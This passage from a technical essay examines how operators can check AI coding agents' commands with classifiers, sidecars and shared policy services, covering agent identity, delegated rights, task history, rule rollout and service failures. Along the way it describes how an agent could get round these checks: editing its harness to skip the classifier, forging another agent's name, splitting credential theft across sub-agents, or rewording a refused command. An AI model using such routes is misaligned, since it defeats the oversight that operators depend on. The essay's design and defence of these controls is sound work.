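Giving each agent a sidecar prevents agents from delaying one another, but sub-agents that run in the same container as the agent that started them share its sidecar. If they issue 20 commands at once, a queue forms there too. A fixed-rule check clears that queue in a few milliseconds. A language model in the sidecar would take as long as a shared one, and idle models in other sidecars couldn't process any of the waiting commands.

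Sub-agents may also need checks of their own. In auto mode, Anthropic runs the classifier when an agent hands over a task and again when the sub-agent returns its results. Twenty sub-agents therefore need 40 checks in addition to the checks on their commands. The check on return covers everything the sub-agent did, so it has more text to process than a check on one command.

### Local rules with a shared judge

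An operator can keep the rules beside each agent and share only the judge. Only the commands that the rules can't settle then cross the network, so the formula becomes

```
delay = static check + share escalated × (network hop + queue + judge time)
```

The table below compares this design with two simpler ones, using CARE's times and its 30-billion-parameter judge. It uses PayPal's 4 milliseconds as a cautious estimate of the network hop, and leaves out time spent in queues and the short hop between containers in a pod. Both shared designs have two copies of the judge.

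| Design | Average delay | Total wait per agent per day | Requests across the network per day | Memory for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and judge beside each agent | 2.3 ms | 1.1 s | 0 | 12 TB |
| Rules and judge both shared | 6.3 ms | 3.1 s | 100,000 | 120 GB |
| Local rules, shared judge | 2.4 ms | 1.2 s | About 4,200 | 120 GB |

The mixed design is nearly as fast as the fully local one and uses a hundredth of the memory. But it saves only about two seconds per agent per day compared with the fully shared design, too little to justify running 200 sidecars. A better reason to use it is that it handles most bursts well. If 200 agents each propose a command at once, the rules settle most of them locally and only about eight reach the two copies of the judge, which clear them in about 0.2 seconds. This doesn't help if all the agents propose the same doubtful command, such as an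 `rsync` copy at the end of a nightly job.

In the mixed design, the judge never receives the commands that the local rules allow, so the central service has no record of most of what the agents do. The sidecars can send it copies of those commands in the background. The central service can't use the copies to stop a command, but it can look for patterns in them afterwards. In PayPal's gateway, Envoy similarly sends a copy of each model's reply to a separate metrics service without waiting for a response, so the copying doesn't delay the user.

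Claude Code's auto mode divides the work in a similar way, with fixed rules in the harness and a two-stage classifier behind them. The first stage has a false-positive rate of 8.5%, so about one harmless call in twelve has to wait for the slower second stage. In its account of the design, Anthropic doesn't say how long either stage takes, so the total can't be calculated with the formula.

### Checking on the provider's servers

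A provider that already runs the agent's model can also run the classifier on its own servers. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page of independent notes that cites Anthropic's changelog, reports that Anthropic made this the default in version 2.1.278, on September 19, 2026. According to the notes, Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier, whose tokens had previously counted towards each user's usage.

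Anthropic's documentation supports part of this account. *Choose a permission mode* states that a second model reviews actions in auto mode and that Anthropic can temporarily turn the mode off from its servers, but neither fact establishes where the classifier runs. Anthropic's rule for a hook that changes a command after the server has reviewed it is stronger evidence, because the rule makes sense only if the server does the reviewing. The date, the version number and the end of the charge come from the independent notes.

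This arrangement spares the operator the cost of running a model and may also save a network trip. But when a command's safety depends on facts from the agent's machine, such as whether a folder contains uncommitted work, Claude Code still has to make an extra trip to send those facts to the classifier.

An operator with a fleet of unattended agents doesn't get this protection automatically. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, interactive terminal sessions normally start in auto mode. Sessions that a script launches with `claude -p` or Anthropic's Agent SDK start in Manual mode, as do sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, users of these three platforms and other gateways can also opt out of the server-side classifier with an environment variable. The `/status` command shows where the classifier is running.

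### Checking inside the agent's process

In-process checks are the fastest option. Microsoft's full set of checks took a median of 0.069 milliseconds, compared with PayPal's 4 milliseconds. For an agent that runs 500 commands a day, that difference adds up to about two seconds a day. Speed matters much more in a service mesh, where a single request may pass through many proxies. For agents, the stronger argument for in-process checks is simplicity, because a developer who runs one agent on a laptop can install a library instead of maintaining a second container.

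The operator gives up some security in return. Mostafaei and Van Liempd acknowledge that a compromised application could bypass MESHLIB's checks, and that a sidecar provides stronger isolation. Their design limits the damage because Cilium's checks in the kernel still control which other services the application can reach. Unless the operator adds a similar limit, an agent that bypasses an in-process check can run any command that its user account permits.

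MESHLIB also keeps the switch between fast and slow checks outside the application's control. Cilium sends requests through its proxy until the library confirms that it has the current rules, and returns to the proxy when the library shuts down. An agent's harness could similarly use a local library and call a classifier service whenever the library isn't ready. But if the harness decides when to skip the service, an agent that can edit the harness can make it skip the service every time.

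A safer arrangement lets the library refuse commands but never approve them. Every command that it doesn't refuse still goes to the classifier service, so an agent that disables the library gains nothing. But the operator loses nearly all of the speed advantage, because most commands are harmless and must still be sent to the service.

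## Telling agents apart and connecting their actions

A shared service receives commands from every agent, so it must identify the sender of each one before it can apply the right rules. It may also need a record of what other agents on the same task have done, because commands that are acceptable alone can cause harm together.

### Why a name is not proof

In the earlier example, a sub-agent called `tester-2`, working for `lead-1`, proposed `rm -rf build/`. Both names in the request were plain text, so even if the rules let only `lead-1` delete folders, any process that can reach the service could get that permission by writing `lead-1` in its request.

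A private key gives better evidence of an agent's identity. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft standard for checking agents' actions, requires an agent to sign a challenge with its key. The agent must also present a token that lists what it may do, signed by the organisation that runs the agent. Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent an identifier tied to a key, such as `did:mesh:data-analyst:a7f3b2`, and a human sponsor who is accountable for it.

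A signature proves only that someone had the key, so the key should be held by the enforcement point, where the agent's shell can't reach it. An agent may also be able to use its machine's identity, because many cloud servers provide credentials at a fixed internal address. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode has blocked requests for those credentials by default since version 2.1.257.

Keys don't help much in telling apart sub-agents that run inside one process, since they can all use the same key. The service can verify which harness sent a command, but it has to rely on the harness to report which sub-agent proposed the command. An operator who needs stronger proof has to run each sub-agent in its own container with its own key.

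An agent's name also doesn't identify the person it works for. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run. The specification requires a record of the user, the service account, the agent, the session and the permissions each identity had at the time. The system must check these claims against trusted sources, including whether anyone has revoked them, and deny or flag any action whose origin it can't verify.

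Not all products support rules this detailed. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, applies its rules to users, teams and virtual accounts. Its documentation lists rules for named agents and for calls several delegations away from the user as "coming soon".

### Passing on fewer rights

When an agent starts a sub-agent, something has to determine what the sub-agent may do. In Microsoft's toolkit, as mosiddi describes it, a parent that can read and write may give its sub-agent read access only, and it can never pass on more than it has. Rights can therefore only shrink along a chain of agents:

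```
rights(sub-agent) ⊆ rights(parent) ⊆ rights(first agent)
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". In the example, `lead-1` could let `tester-2` read files and run tests but not delete anything. The service would then refuse `rm -rf build/` even though nobody had told it that the user wanted to keep the reports.

This protection has two gaps. Tests are programs and can delete files themselves, so the operator still needs a sandbox or kernel rule to enforce the limit. The sub-agent can also ask its parent, which has the right to delete the folder, to do so. Errico describes the reverse case, in which a manipulated agent gives another agent an instruction that looks legitimate. Limiting rights therefore works best when something also checks the messages between agents.

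Tran and colleagues propose that agents start with no access and receive narrow, revocable permissions from a trusted authority. Each permission would name a destination, a type of data and a purpose. They leave open how narrow the permissions should be.

Microsoft's toolkit adjusts an agent's rights according to a trust score from 0 to 1,000. By default, new agents are limited to reading inside a sandbox. At 400 they get standard tools, and at 900 they get full access and can change policies. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning it. But a good record is weak evidence of what an agent will do after reading a page with hidden instructions, and an agent that can change policies can weaken its own checks. Operators can change these levels, and removing the right to change policies from the top one would be a sensible start.

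In Claude's Agent SDK, by contrast, sub-agents inherit their parent's mode if the parent runs in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. This is convenient, but it also removes permission checks from the sub-agents of a parent that skips them.

### Three allowed steps

Even agents with narrow rights can do harm together. Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an agent that reads a configuration file, queries a database for credentials and then calls an outside address. The rules may permit each step, but together the steps could amount to theft. The table below divides the three steps among three sub-agents and compares three kinds of classifier.

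| Step | Stateless classifier | Sidecars with separate memories | Shared service with a history for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reader-1` reads the configuration file | Allow | Allow, and the first sidecar records it | Allow, and record it under the task |
| `db-1` fetches the credentials | Allow | Allow, and the second sidecar records it | Allow, and mark the task as holding a secret |
| `sender-1` calls an outside address | Allow | Allow, because the third sidecar has no earlier record | Deny, or ask a person |

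A stateless classifier keeps nothing between requests, so the last call looks like any other outside call. CARE and the LLM judges that Liu and colleagues tested are stateless. Sidecars with separate memories would catch the sequence if one agent carried out all three steps, but here each sidecar has a record of only one step.

If a shared service files its records by agent, `sender-1` still has a clean history. The service has to file them by task instead, so every sub-agent working on a task must include the same task number in its requests. If an agent could choose its own number, it could start again with an empty record. The operator can prevent this by putting the number in the signed credential that the sub-agent receives when it starts.

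The policy engine in Microsoft's toolkit is stateless, so another component has to keep the history. Posta argues for keeping it in a gateway, because the agent's process is untrusted.

### How AARM uses history

In Errico's specification, the system adds to a session's context after every action:

```
new context = old context + action + its output + derived signals
```

The derived signals include how sensitive the data was and which accounts or resources the agent has touched. A rule can then refer to both the current action and the context. One of the paper's examples denies an email to an outside address if the session has already accessed personal data. A similar rule for the three sub-agents would be:

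```
if the destination is outside the company
and the task has accessed a secret
then deny
```

The specification sorts actions that need special treatment into four classes.

| Class | Fixed rule alone | Effect of the context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | None | `rm -rf /` |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading customer records |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting records after the user asked to clean up test data |
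| Context-dependent defer | Unclear | Hold the action until more is known | Changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window |

The third class shows that history can prevent false alarms as well as catch attacks. A similar rule in auto mode lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session.

AARM also recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the user's request. A model turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the system compares them:

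```
distance = 1 − cosine similarity(request, action)
```

The distance is close to 0 when the two have similar meanings. Measuring it could flag an agent that starts by preparing for a meeting and ends up reading confidential strategy documents. It would be less useful against an attack that resembles the task, such as leaking data to an outside address during a job that legitimately involves outside calls. Errico sets no general threshold and leaves each operator to find one by testing.

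AARM is a specification, and the paper contains no measurements and calls coordination between agents unsolved. AARM's core rules require a history for each session, so three sub-agents in three sessions could still pass its checks unless the operator links the sessions.

### Evidence that history helps

Fernandez tested the same scoring rules with and without memory. One simulated agent sent 500 identical requests to transfer money, each with a risk score of 35. The system approved requests that scored below 40 and denied those that scored 70 or more. Without memory, it approved all 500.

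With memory, repetition raised the score. The third request got 15 extra points, which sent it to a person, and the eleventh got another 20, which brought it to 70. The system approved two requests, referred eight to a person and denied three. After the third denial, it blocked the remaining 487.

This result follows almost directly from the rules, since only a system that counts actions can notice repetition. The counting system would have stopped a company's run of 500 genuine payments at the same point. The test also covers only one repeated action, so it provides little evidence about sequences of different actions.

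Other experiments by Fernandez show that the system's decisions depend heavily on which requests it counts together. In an earlier version, 11 harmless reads of public data raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, so the system denied the transfer instead of asking a person. The newer version counts requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource. That removes the false denial, but it wouldn't connect the three steps in the table, because each has a different agent, action and resource.

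Counting requests separately for each agent also gives every agent its own allowance. In the newer version, each agent could make two approved requests before the system stepped in, so 20 sub-agents could make 40 in total. Counting requests across the whole task or resource would prevent this, but it could also block a busy group of agents doing legitimate work.

Better evidence comes from a related setting. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that connected activity across user accounts. It caught 81% to 87% of simulated misuse campaigns, compared with 75% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

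### The price of a shared history

A server can easily store the history, but a single task's history can be far too long for an LLM judge to reread at every check. If 200 agents together run 100,000 commands a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, the service stores 200 megabytes a day. With 50 kilobytes of output for each command, the total is about 5 gigabytes, which is still modest for a server. But a task with 300 commands would then have 15 megabytes of history, or roughly four million tokens.

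The service can summarise or drop old steps, but it may then lose the step that makes a later command dangerous. It can also keep short labels, such as "accessed a secret", and discard the output. Labels are small and quick to check, but crude. Once the task has that label, the rule above would block every outside call, including a legitimate one to a payment provider. AARM makes this worse by treating any data the system can't classify as highly sensitive.

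Looking up the history adds some delay. Fernandez measured less than a microsecond for the decision itself, and estimates that the lookup takes 0.1 to 1 millisecond in Redis, an in-memory database, or 1 to 5 milliseconds in PostgreSQL, a conventional one. Even the slower lookup is short compared with the time an agent's model takes for each step.

Keeping the record consistent is harder, because agents can act at the same time. Suppose `db-1` fetches the credentials while `sender-1` is asking to call the outside address. If the service judges the call before it has recorded the fetch, it allows the call. Similarly, if 20 sub-agents send the same request at once, the service could judge every request against an empty record. The service can prevent this by handling one request at a time for each task and recording it before answering. The sub-agents then have to queue, which removes some of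 the benefit of running them in parallel.

The enforcement point also has to report to the service what happened after each verdict. If `db-1` had permission to fetch the credentials but the database was down, the task holds no secret, and blocking later calls as if it did would be a mistake.

A shared history also collects users' requests, file names and perhaps passwords from many agents in one place, so anyone who breaks into it gets all of them. Even a denial can reveal to one agent that, for instance, another has read the payroll. Labels reduce this risk, and so does deleting the history when a task ends. AARM recommends an append-only log with a chain of hashes to reveal tampering. Removing a single sensitive entry would break that chain, so an operator who expects deletion requests is better off keeping a separate log for each task.

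### The Chicago design

Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago propose another way to connect agents. A central control plane writes the policies, and a sidecar beside each agent applies them to the agent's messages to other agents and to its use of tools, files and outside services.

Fixed rules settle the clear cases. The sidecar evaluates the rest using the sensitivity of the data, the agent's role, the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions. It can allow the request, remove part of it, deny it or refer it to a person.

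For messages, the design draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A medical detail may be appropriate in a health app but not in a message to a restaurant-booking service. Tran and colleagues suggest turning such norms into a function, `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`, that runs each time one agent sends data to another.

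This could stop the theft without a shared history. If `db-1` sends the password to `sender-1`, the sidecar can remove it from the message, leaving `sender-1` with nothing to leak. This depends on the label staying attached to the password, which is difficult once a model has summarised or reworded the data. The password could also travel through a shared folder. The design is meant to cover file access, but shell commands don't automatically pass through a sidecar.

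The proposal is a design without measurements, so nobody knows how often its checks would be right or how much delay they would add. Besides the risk of manipulated context, its authors list several limits:

- The sidecars have no control over data after it leaves the company.
- They check what an agent sends but not what it receives. Incoming data is harder to check because its sender can hide or falsify the information that the policy needs.
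- Fixed rules work well when the operator knows all the agents in advance, but agents often create sub-agents and use new tools at run time.
- An agent's role may change during a task, and reassessing it more often takes more computing.

The third limit is the most serious for coding agents, which routinely create sub-agents. A sub-agent in its parent's container shares the parent's sidecar, so messages between the two may never pass through that sidecar. Roles are another weak point, because each agent declares its own role and trust level when it registers, and the control plane derives the agent's permissions from them. Unless the control plane verifies this declaration, it is no more reliable than a name an agent puts in a request.

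### Sub-agents in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has checks for sub-agents that people already use. Anthropic describes three:

1. **Before the work:** The classifier reviews the task that the parent wants to delegate and can block it. This requires version 2.1.178 or later.
2. **During the work:** The sub-agent's actions go through the same checks as the parent's. Claude Code ignores any permission mode in the sub-agent's own settings, so those settings can't loosen the checks.
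3. **After the work:** The classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did. If it finds a problem, Claude Code puts a warning at the top of the results.

The first check catches a parent's instruction before it can be mistaken for the user's request. The last check covers a sub-agent that started with a harmless task but encountered a prompt injection while doing it. Anthropic chose to attach a warning to the results rather than discard them, so the last check can't undo a command that has already run, and the parent's model may act on the results despite the warning. If another safety system blocks the review, the parent still gets the results, with a note to treat them as untrusted.

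Agents can also influence each other in the middle of a task. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has reviewed messages that Claude sends to other agents, although its default rules allow messages between agents working together in one session. It also blocks attempts to launch a separate agent with safety checks turned off, which would otherwise make it easy to bypass all three checks.

In the three-step example, the check before the third sub-agent starts is probably the best chance to stop the theft. At that point the classifier can compare the user's request with the instruction to call an outside address. It doesn't receive the output of earlier steps, so its input may not show that the task now holds a password. An operator can supply this fact through a hook that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the classifier, such as "this result contained a database password". A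 shared service with a task history could write such notes.

Anthropic's published error rates cover the classifier as a whole and don't show how well the checks on delegated work perform.

### The same mistake for every agent

Using one classifier for all agents also means that they share its errors. Suppose five sub-agents each try a differently worded version of a dangerous command, and the classifier detects 76% of such commands, about the rate measured for CARE. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

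```
1 − 0.76⁵ = 75%
```

One classifier's mistakes are rarely independent, because a gap in its rules affects every command the rules don't cover. In the extreme case, the five versions are so similar that the classifier treats them all alike.

| | Independent mistakes | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt passes | 75% | 24% |
| All five pass | 0.08% | 24% |
| Average number that pass | 1.2 | 1.2 |

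Shared mistakes make the worst outcome about 300 times more likely, even though they don't increase the average number of dangerous commands that pass, and they make it less likely that any pass at all. An attacker who finds one command that works can use it against every agent in the company. False alarms are shared too, so one bad rule can stop the same harmless job on 200 agents at once.

Giving each agent its own sidecar doesn't help if all the sidecars run the same classifier. A shared history can help when the attempts differ, because several denials within one task are a warning sign even if they come from different sub-agents, but it doesn't stop a command that passes the first time.

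For that, the operator needs a second check that makes different mistakes. Another language model may not be different enough, especially if it's closely related to the first or to the agent's model. Auto mode's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but when the agent runs on Sonnet 4.6, the classifier normally uses that model too. A kernel rule that protects a folder has its own gaps, but they don't depend on how the command is worded.

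## Writing rules centrally and changing them for every agent

Suppose an operator wants to stop agents from installing software with commands such as `curl https://example.com/install.sh | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it before anyone can read it. If a dozen teams have built agents in Python, TypeScript and Java, and each agent contains its own rules, every team has to write the ban, test it and release a new version, and the ban is incomplete until the last team finishes. With a classifier service, the operator changes one rule in the service and doesn't have to modify the agents.

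The Strands Agents project, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, argues for an add-on called Agent Control on the grounds that safety logic inside agent code scatters the policy, makes audits harder and forces a new release for every change. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a similar system in which security and compliance teams write rules in ordinary language, Amazon's software converts them into the rule language Cedar, and a gateway applies them. Uppala adds that people can audit and test a single policy file without depending on any agent's code.

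*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested adding rules to a central system after deployment. The rules took effect without changes to the agents' code, prompts or models. The test doesn't show how much work this would save a company.

A new rule can use only the information that enforcement points already send. The ban on `curl ... | bash` needs just the command, but a rule that depends on the user's task requires changes to every harness that doesn't already send it. Changes to agents also create work for the people who write the rules. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks users' requests to customer-facing agents and the agents' final replies, but not the actions in between. The system relies on a description of what each agent is for, which can go out of date whenever a team adds a tool or rewrites a prompt.

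The argument supports central rules more than it supports a separate container. Agent Control's plugin runs inside the agent's program and gets its rules from a server, so it can pick up the ban without a new release. A separate service helps more when the classifier's own code changes, for example to add a better parser, because a library would need that update in every agent.

### One rule change at PayPal

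PayPal's gateway governs spending and access to models rather than commands, and the company is still extending it to tool calls and agents. But Sasidharan and colleagues describe in detail how a rule reaches every copy of the gateway. For example, a business unit might want a new monthly limit on each employee's spending on a vendor's largest models.

1. The unit's administrator enters the limit. The control plane validates it and rejects any limit above a maximum that the company has locked.
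2. A company-wide administrator approves or rejects the request. Nobody may approve their own, and a rejection must include a comment. PayPal can tie the approval to the exact change under review, which exposes any edit made in the meantime. It can also allow some changes to skip this step.
3. The control plane saves the rule and a record of the change in a single database transaction, so it can't save one without the other.
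4. A program packs the current rules and the data they need into a bundle with a version tag.
5. Each copy of the gateway regularly asks whether the tag has changed. If it has, the copy downloads the new bundle and loads it without restarting.
6. If the bundle fails to load, the copy keeps the last good version. A copy whose very first bundle is faulty refuses to serve requests.
7. The new limit starts in shadow mode. The gateway works out whom it would have blocked and logs the result, but blocks nobody. Administrators turn on enforcement once they understand the effect.

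The control plane reports the saved version and the enforced version separately, so the administrator can tell when a change is live.

Most of this would work for command rules too, since the steps don't depend on what the rules are about. But validation is less useful. Software can easily check that a spending limit is below a maximum, but not whether a correctly written ban on a command is too broad. Keeping the last good version is also riskier. If the new bundle contains an urgent ban, a copy that fails to load it will keep allowing the command, so the operator needs an alarm for copies stuck on an old version.

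Spending rules are also easier to preview than command rules. The gateway already keeps a total of what each person has spent, so an administrator can test a draft limit against the current month's spending. An operator needs a record of past commands to preview a command rule.

### Shadow mode for commands

AWS lets an operator put individual rules in shadow mode by marking them `LOG_ONLY`. Its policy engine evaluates these rules alongside those marked `ACTIVE`, but only the active ones affect the verdict. An operator could try out the ban on `curl ... | bash` while the existing rules stay in force. A new rule is active by default, so if its author forgets to set the mode, it takes effect without a trial.

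Shadow mode is good at measuring false alarms, because nearly all ordinary commands are harmless. If a rule flags none of *n* harmless commands, its false-positive rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For a day with 100,000 commands, that gives

```
3 / 100,000 = 0.003%
```

or at most about three false alarms a day. This holds only if later days are similar, and a one-day trial would probably miss a job that runs once a month.

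The same trial provides little evidence about detection, since ordinary work contains few dangerous commands, so the operator also has to test the rule on a collection of attacks. Shadow mode also can't show what an agent does after a refusal. An agent that can't run `curl ... | bash` might save the script to a file and then run `bash install.sh`, which the new rule doesn't forbid.

The operator can look for such workarounds by enforcing the rule for a few agents first. At Uber, Pal and colleagues copy the current policy, edit and test the copy offline, and have someone review it. They then run it in shadow mode and enforce it on a limited scale. If the results get worse, they restore the old version.

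Uber also uses shadow mode to find legitimate requests missing from its description of an agent, and adds them to the list of allowed requests. An operator who did the same with commands would need to review each addition, because the log may include commands that the agents should never have run.

### When copies hold different versions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says that policy changes take effect across all agents immediately. With polling, they take a little longer. PayPal's gateway evaluates its rules with Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The sample settings in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* make each copy of the engine check for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds.

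Suppose 200 sidecars each check every 20 seconds, at different moments. After the operator publishes the ban, the average sidecar goes on using the old rules for 10 seconds. If the agents run 100,000 commands a day between them, the number judged under the old rules is about

```
100,000 / 86,400 × 10 = 12
```

With checks every five minutes, it would be about 174. More frequent checks add traffic. At 20-second intervals, the sidecars would send 864,000 requests a day, more than eight for every command, although most would get only a short reply that nothing had changed. Open Policy Agent can reduce both the traffic and the delay through long polling, in which the server holds each request until a new bundle is ready or a time limit expires.

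Checking twelve commands against the old rules will seldom matter. A delayed update matters more when a shared service runs several copies, because an agent could resend a refused command and reach a copy that still has the old rules. If each verdict includes the policy version, the enforcement point can reject any verdict made under an older version than the latest one it has received.

MESHLIB's switch between proxy and library closes this gap. In Mostafaei and Van Liempd's protocol, each new set of rules has a sequence number, and the proxy handles requests until the library has installed the rules and acknowledged that number.

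In a multi-agent system, each sidecar could judge commands only after acknowledging the new version of the rules. Until then, a central copy that already had the new rules would judge them instead. Mostafaei and Van Liempd measured speed and resource use but not what happened to requests during an update, so the evidence for the guarantee comes from the protocol's design.

### When the policy is a trained model

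A new rule about `curl` can change the verdict only on commands that match it, whereas a new version of a trained model can change the verdict on any command. The model's changed verdicts may not show up in summary figures. The table shows a hypothetical example in which two versions of a model judge the same 100,000 commands.

| | New version allows | New version denies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version allows | 98,600 | 400 |
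| Old version denies | 400 | 600 |

Both versions deny 1% of commands, so the denial rate would not change. But 400 commands that used to run would now be blocked, perhaps all from one team's release process, and 400 that used to be blocked would now run.

Before a release, the operator should therefore run recorded commands through both versions and read the ones that get different results. At 30 seconds each, 800 such commands would take one person about seven hours. If time is short, the newly allowed commands should get more attention, because the operator can reverse a wrong denial but often can't undo a deletion. The operator should also add known attacks to the recorded commands, for the same reason as in shadow mode.

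When PayPal replaced its policy engine, Sasidharan and colleagues ran the old and new engines side by side, and their tests required identical decisions. That test suits a replacement that should behave exactly like the original. Testing a new model is harder because it is meant to change some verdicts, and a person has to decide which changes are improvements.

A replay is accurate only if the log contains everything the classifier received, including the working directory and the user's task. The score at which the classifier denies a command may also need adjusting, since a new model can give higher or lower scores overall. Even a small shift in CARE's threshold multiplied its false alarms.

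If a classifier depends on a model that another company hosts, the operator should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise the provider could change the model before the operator has tested the change by replay.

### One log for every decision

With a central log, an investigator can find every agent that ran a certain command without collecting records from each team. Each entry in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* includes the input, the result, the version of the rules and an identifier for the decision. It can also include data that a rule fetched from outside sources, such as the response to a web request, so that an engineer can replay the decision. Chen and colleagues' audit records also include the rule or stage that made the decision and the evidence for it.

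A log can lose entries without anyone noticing. PayPal's gateway first sent its usage records through an in-memory queue. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, records disappeared when the queue filled up, a program shut down or a user disconnected early. PayPal now takes them from the access log of its Envoy proxy, which also covers rejected and interrupted requests. Open Policy Agent can also drop entries if the operator limits how many it may store each second and traffic exceeds that limit. An operator who needs a complete record could have the service save each verdict before sending it, which would add some delay.

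Secrets end up in the log, as they do in a shared task history. A command such as `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer 9f3c..." https://api.example.com` contains a working credential. Open Policy Agent can erase or replace chosen fields before it sends an entry to the central server. This works well for a field called `password`, but a shell command is usually a single field, and erasing it would make the entry useless. The operator has to find the secret in the command and replace only that part.

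Replacing a secret with a word such as `REDACTED` might also change the classifier's verdict in a later replay. PayPal's gateway can replace sensitive values with invented ones in the same format before a prompt leaves the company. A log could do the same, which would preserve the form of each command. PayPal finds the values with fixed patterns and a trained model, but Sasidharan and colleagues warn that detection reduces exposure without eliminating it. Access to the log must therefore be restricted as well.

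### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A central change can also spread a mistake to every machine. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to calculate the score. Bot operators change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

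Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file then began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Visitors to many customers' websites got error pages.

The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the creation of new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an old one that worked. Everything was back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

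The bot model resembles a command-safety classifier because it scores every request and a central system updates it often to keep up with attackers. Cloudflare's older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots ended up blocking real people. If a command classifier failed in the same way and zero meant "safe", it would allow every command without producing an error.

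Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the file could spread because Cloudflare sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds, although it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees. The company was still fixing this when a second outage occurred on December 5. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had turned off a tool that tests new rules before customers get them. The command reached every server within seconds and exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, the outage affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The tool served much the same purpose as shadow mode, so even rules that block nothing can cause an outage if they run in the same program as the live ones.

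In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps the old one. Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure.

A gradual release would catch a crash in a command classifier just as quickly, but smaller errors take longer to detect. Suppose 10 of 200 agents get a new version first, and together they run 5,000 commands a day. If the version doubles the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, false alarms rise from about two an hour to four, which could easily be chance. Over a full day they rise from 50 to 100, which is a clear increase. A version that misses more dangerous commands may go unnoticed, because fewer denials look like an improvement.

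Releasing in stages also leaves agents with different rules for a while, a gap that MESHLIB's acknowledgement is meant to close. An operator can limit the confusion by moving all agents on a task to the new version together. An urgent ban may have to skip the stages, though Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs near-instant changes.

### Exceptions and control of the service

A rule that suits most teams will be wrong for some. For example, a team that tests installation scripts may have to run `curl ... | bash` all day. If the central team refuses an exception, the testers can't do their work and have a reason to look for a way around the classifier. If it grants every request, the exceptions accumulate until nobody can tell what the policy allows.

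PayPal divides the decisions between the company and its business units. A business unit can switch off a model for its own staff without approval, but it can't switch on a model that the company has locked. In trials of new spending limits, an exception moves a person up to the next limit instead of removing the limit. The trials also have end dates. Exceptions to a command rule could follow the same pattern, for example by letting one team run installation scripts from a single address until the end of the month.

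The policy engine has to support such exceptions. In AWS's engine, an active rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it, so a local team can't weaken a central ban by adding its own rule. The central team has to write each exception into the ban itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends templates with adjustable values, which would let each team supply its own list of trusted addresses without changing the rule.

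Central control also makes the service a valuable target. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge this about PayPal's gateway, which handles credentials for every model provider. An attacker who takes over a classifier's control plane could allow every command or stop all the agents at once. If the service can rewrite commands, the attacker could do worse by replacing a harmless command with a malicious one on every machine where an agent works.

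Requiring a second person's approval protects against a careless or dishonest administrator, but not against an attacker who breaks into the server that distributes the rules. Signed bundles help against such an attacker because Open Policy Agent can check each bundle against a public key and keep its existing rules if the check fails. The operator has to turn verification on, and should store the signing key away from the distribution server. Even then, an attacker might be able to send out an old bundle whose signature is still valid, bringing back rules from before the ban. Open Policy Agent doesn't use the signature's date when it verifies a bundle, so the operator needs a separate check that version numbers don't go backwards except in deliberate rollbacks.

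## What happens when the service fails

A classifier service will sometimes return no usable verdict, even when its rules are correct and up to date. The enforcement point must then either run the command unchecked (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

| Failure | What reaches the enforcement point | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | A refused connection | The agent's first commands run unchecked | The agent can't run commands until the service is ready |
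| Unreachable | A refused connection, or nothing at all | Every command runs unchecked | Every command stops |
| Too slow | Nothing before the time limit | The command runs, even if a denial arrives a moment later | The command stops, even if an approval arrives a moment later |
| Error | A status code such as 500 | The command runs, even if it caused the error | The command stops, and may fail again on every retry |
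| Unreadable reply | Text without a clear verdict | The command runs, though the reply may be a garbled denial | The command stops, though the reply may be a garbled approval |

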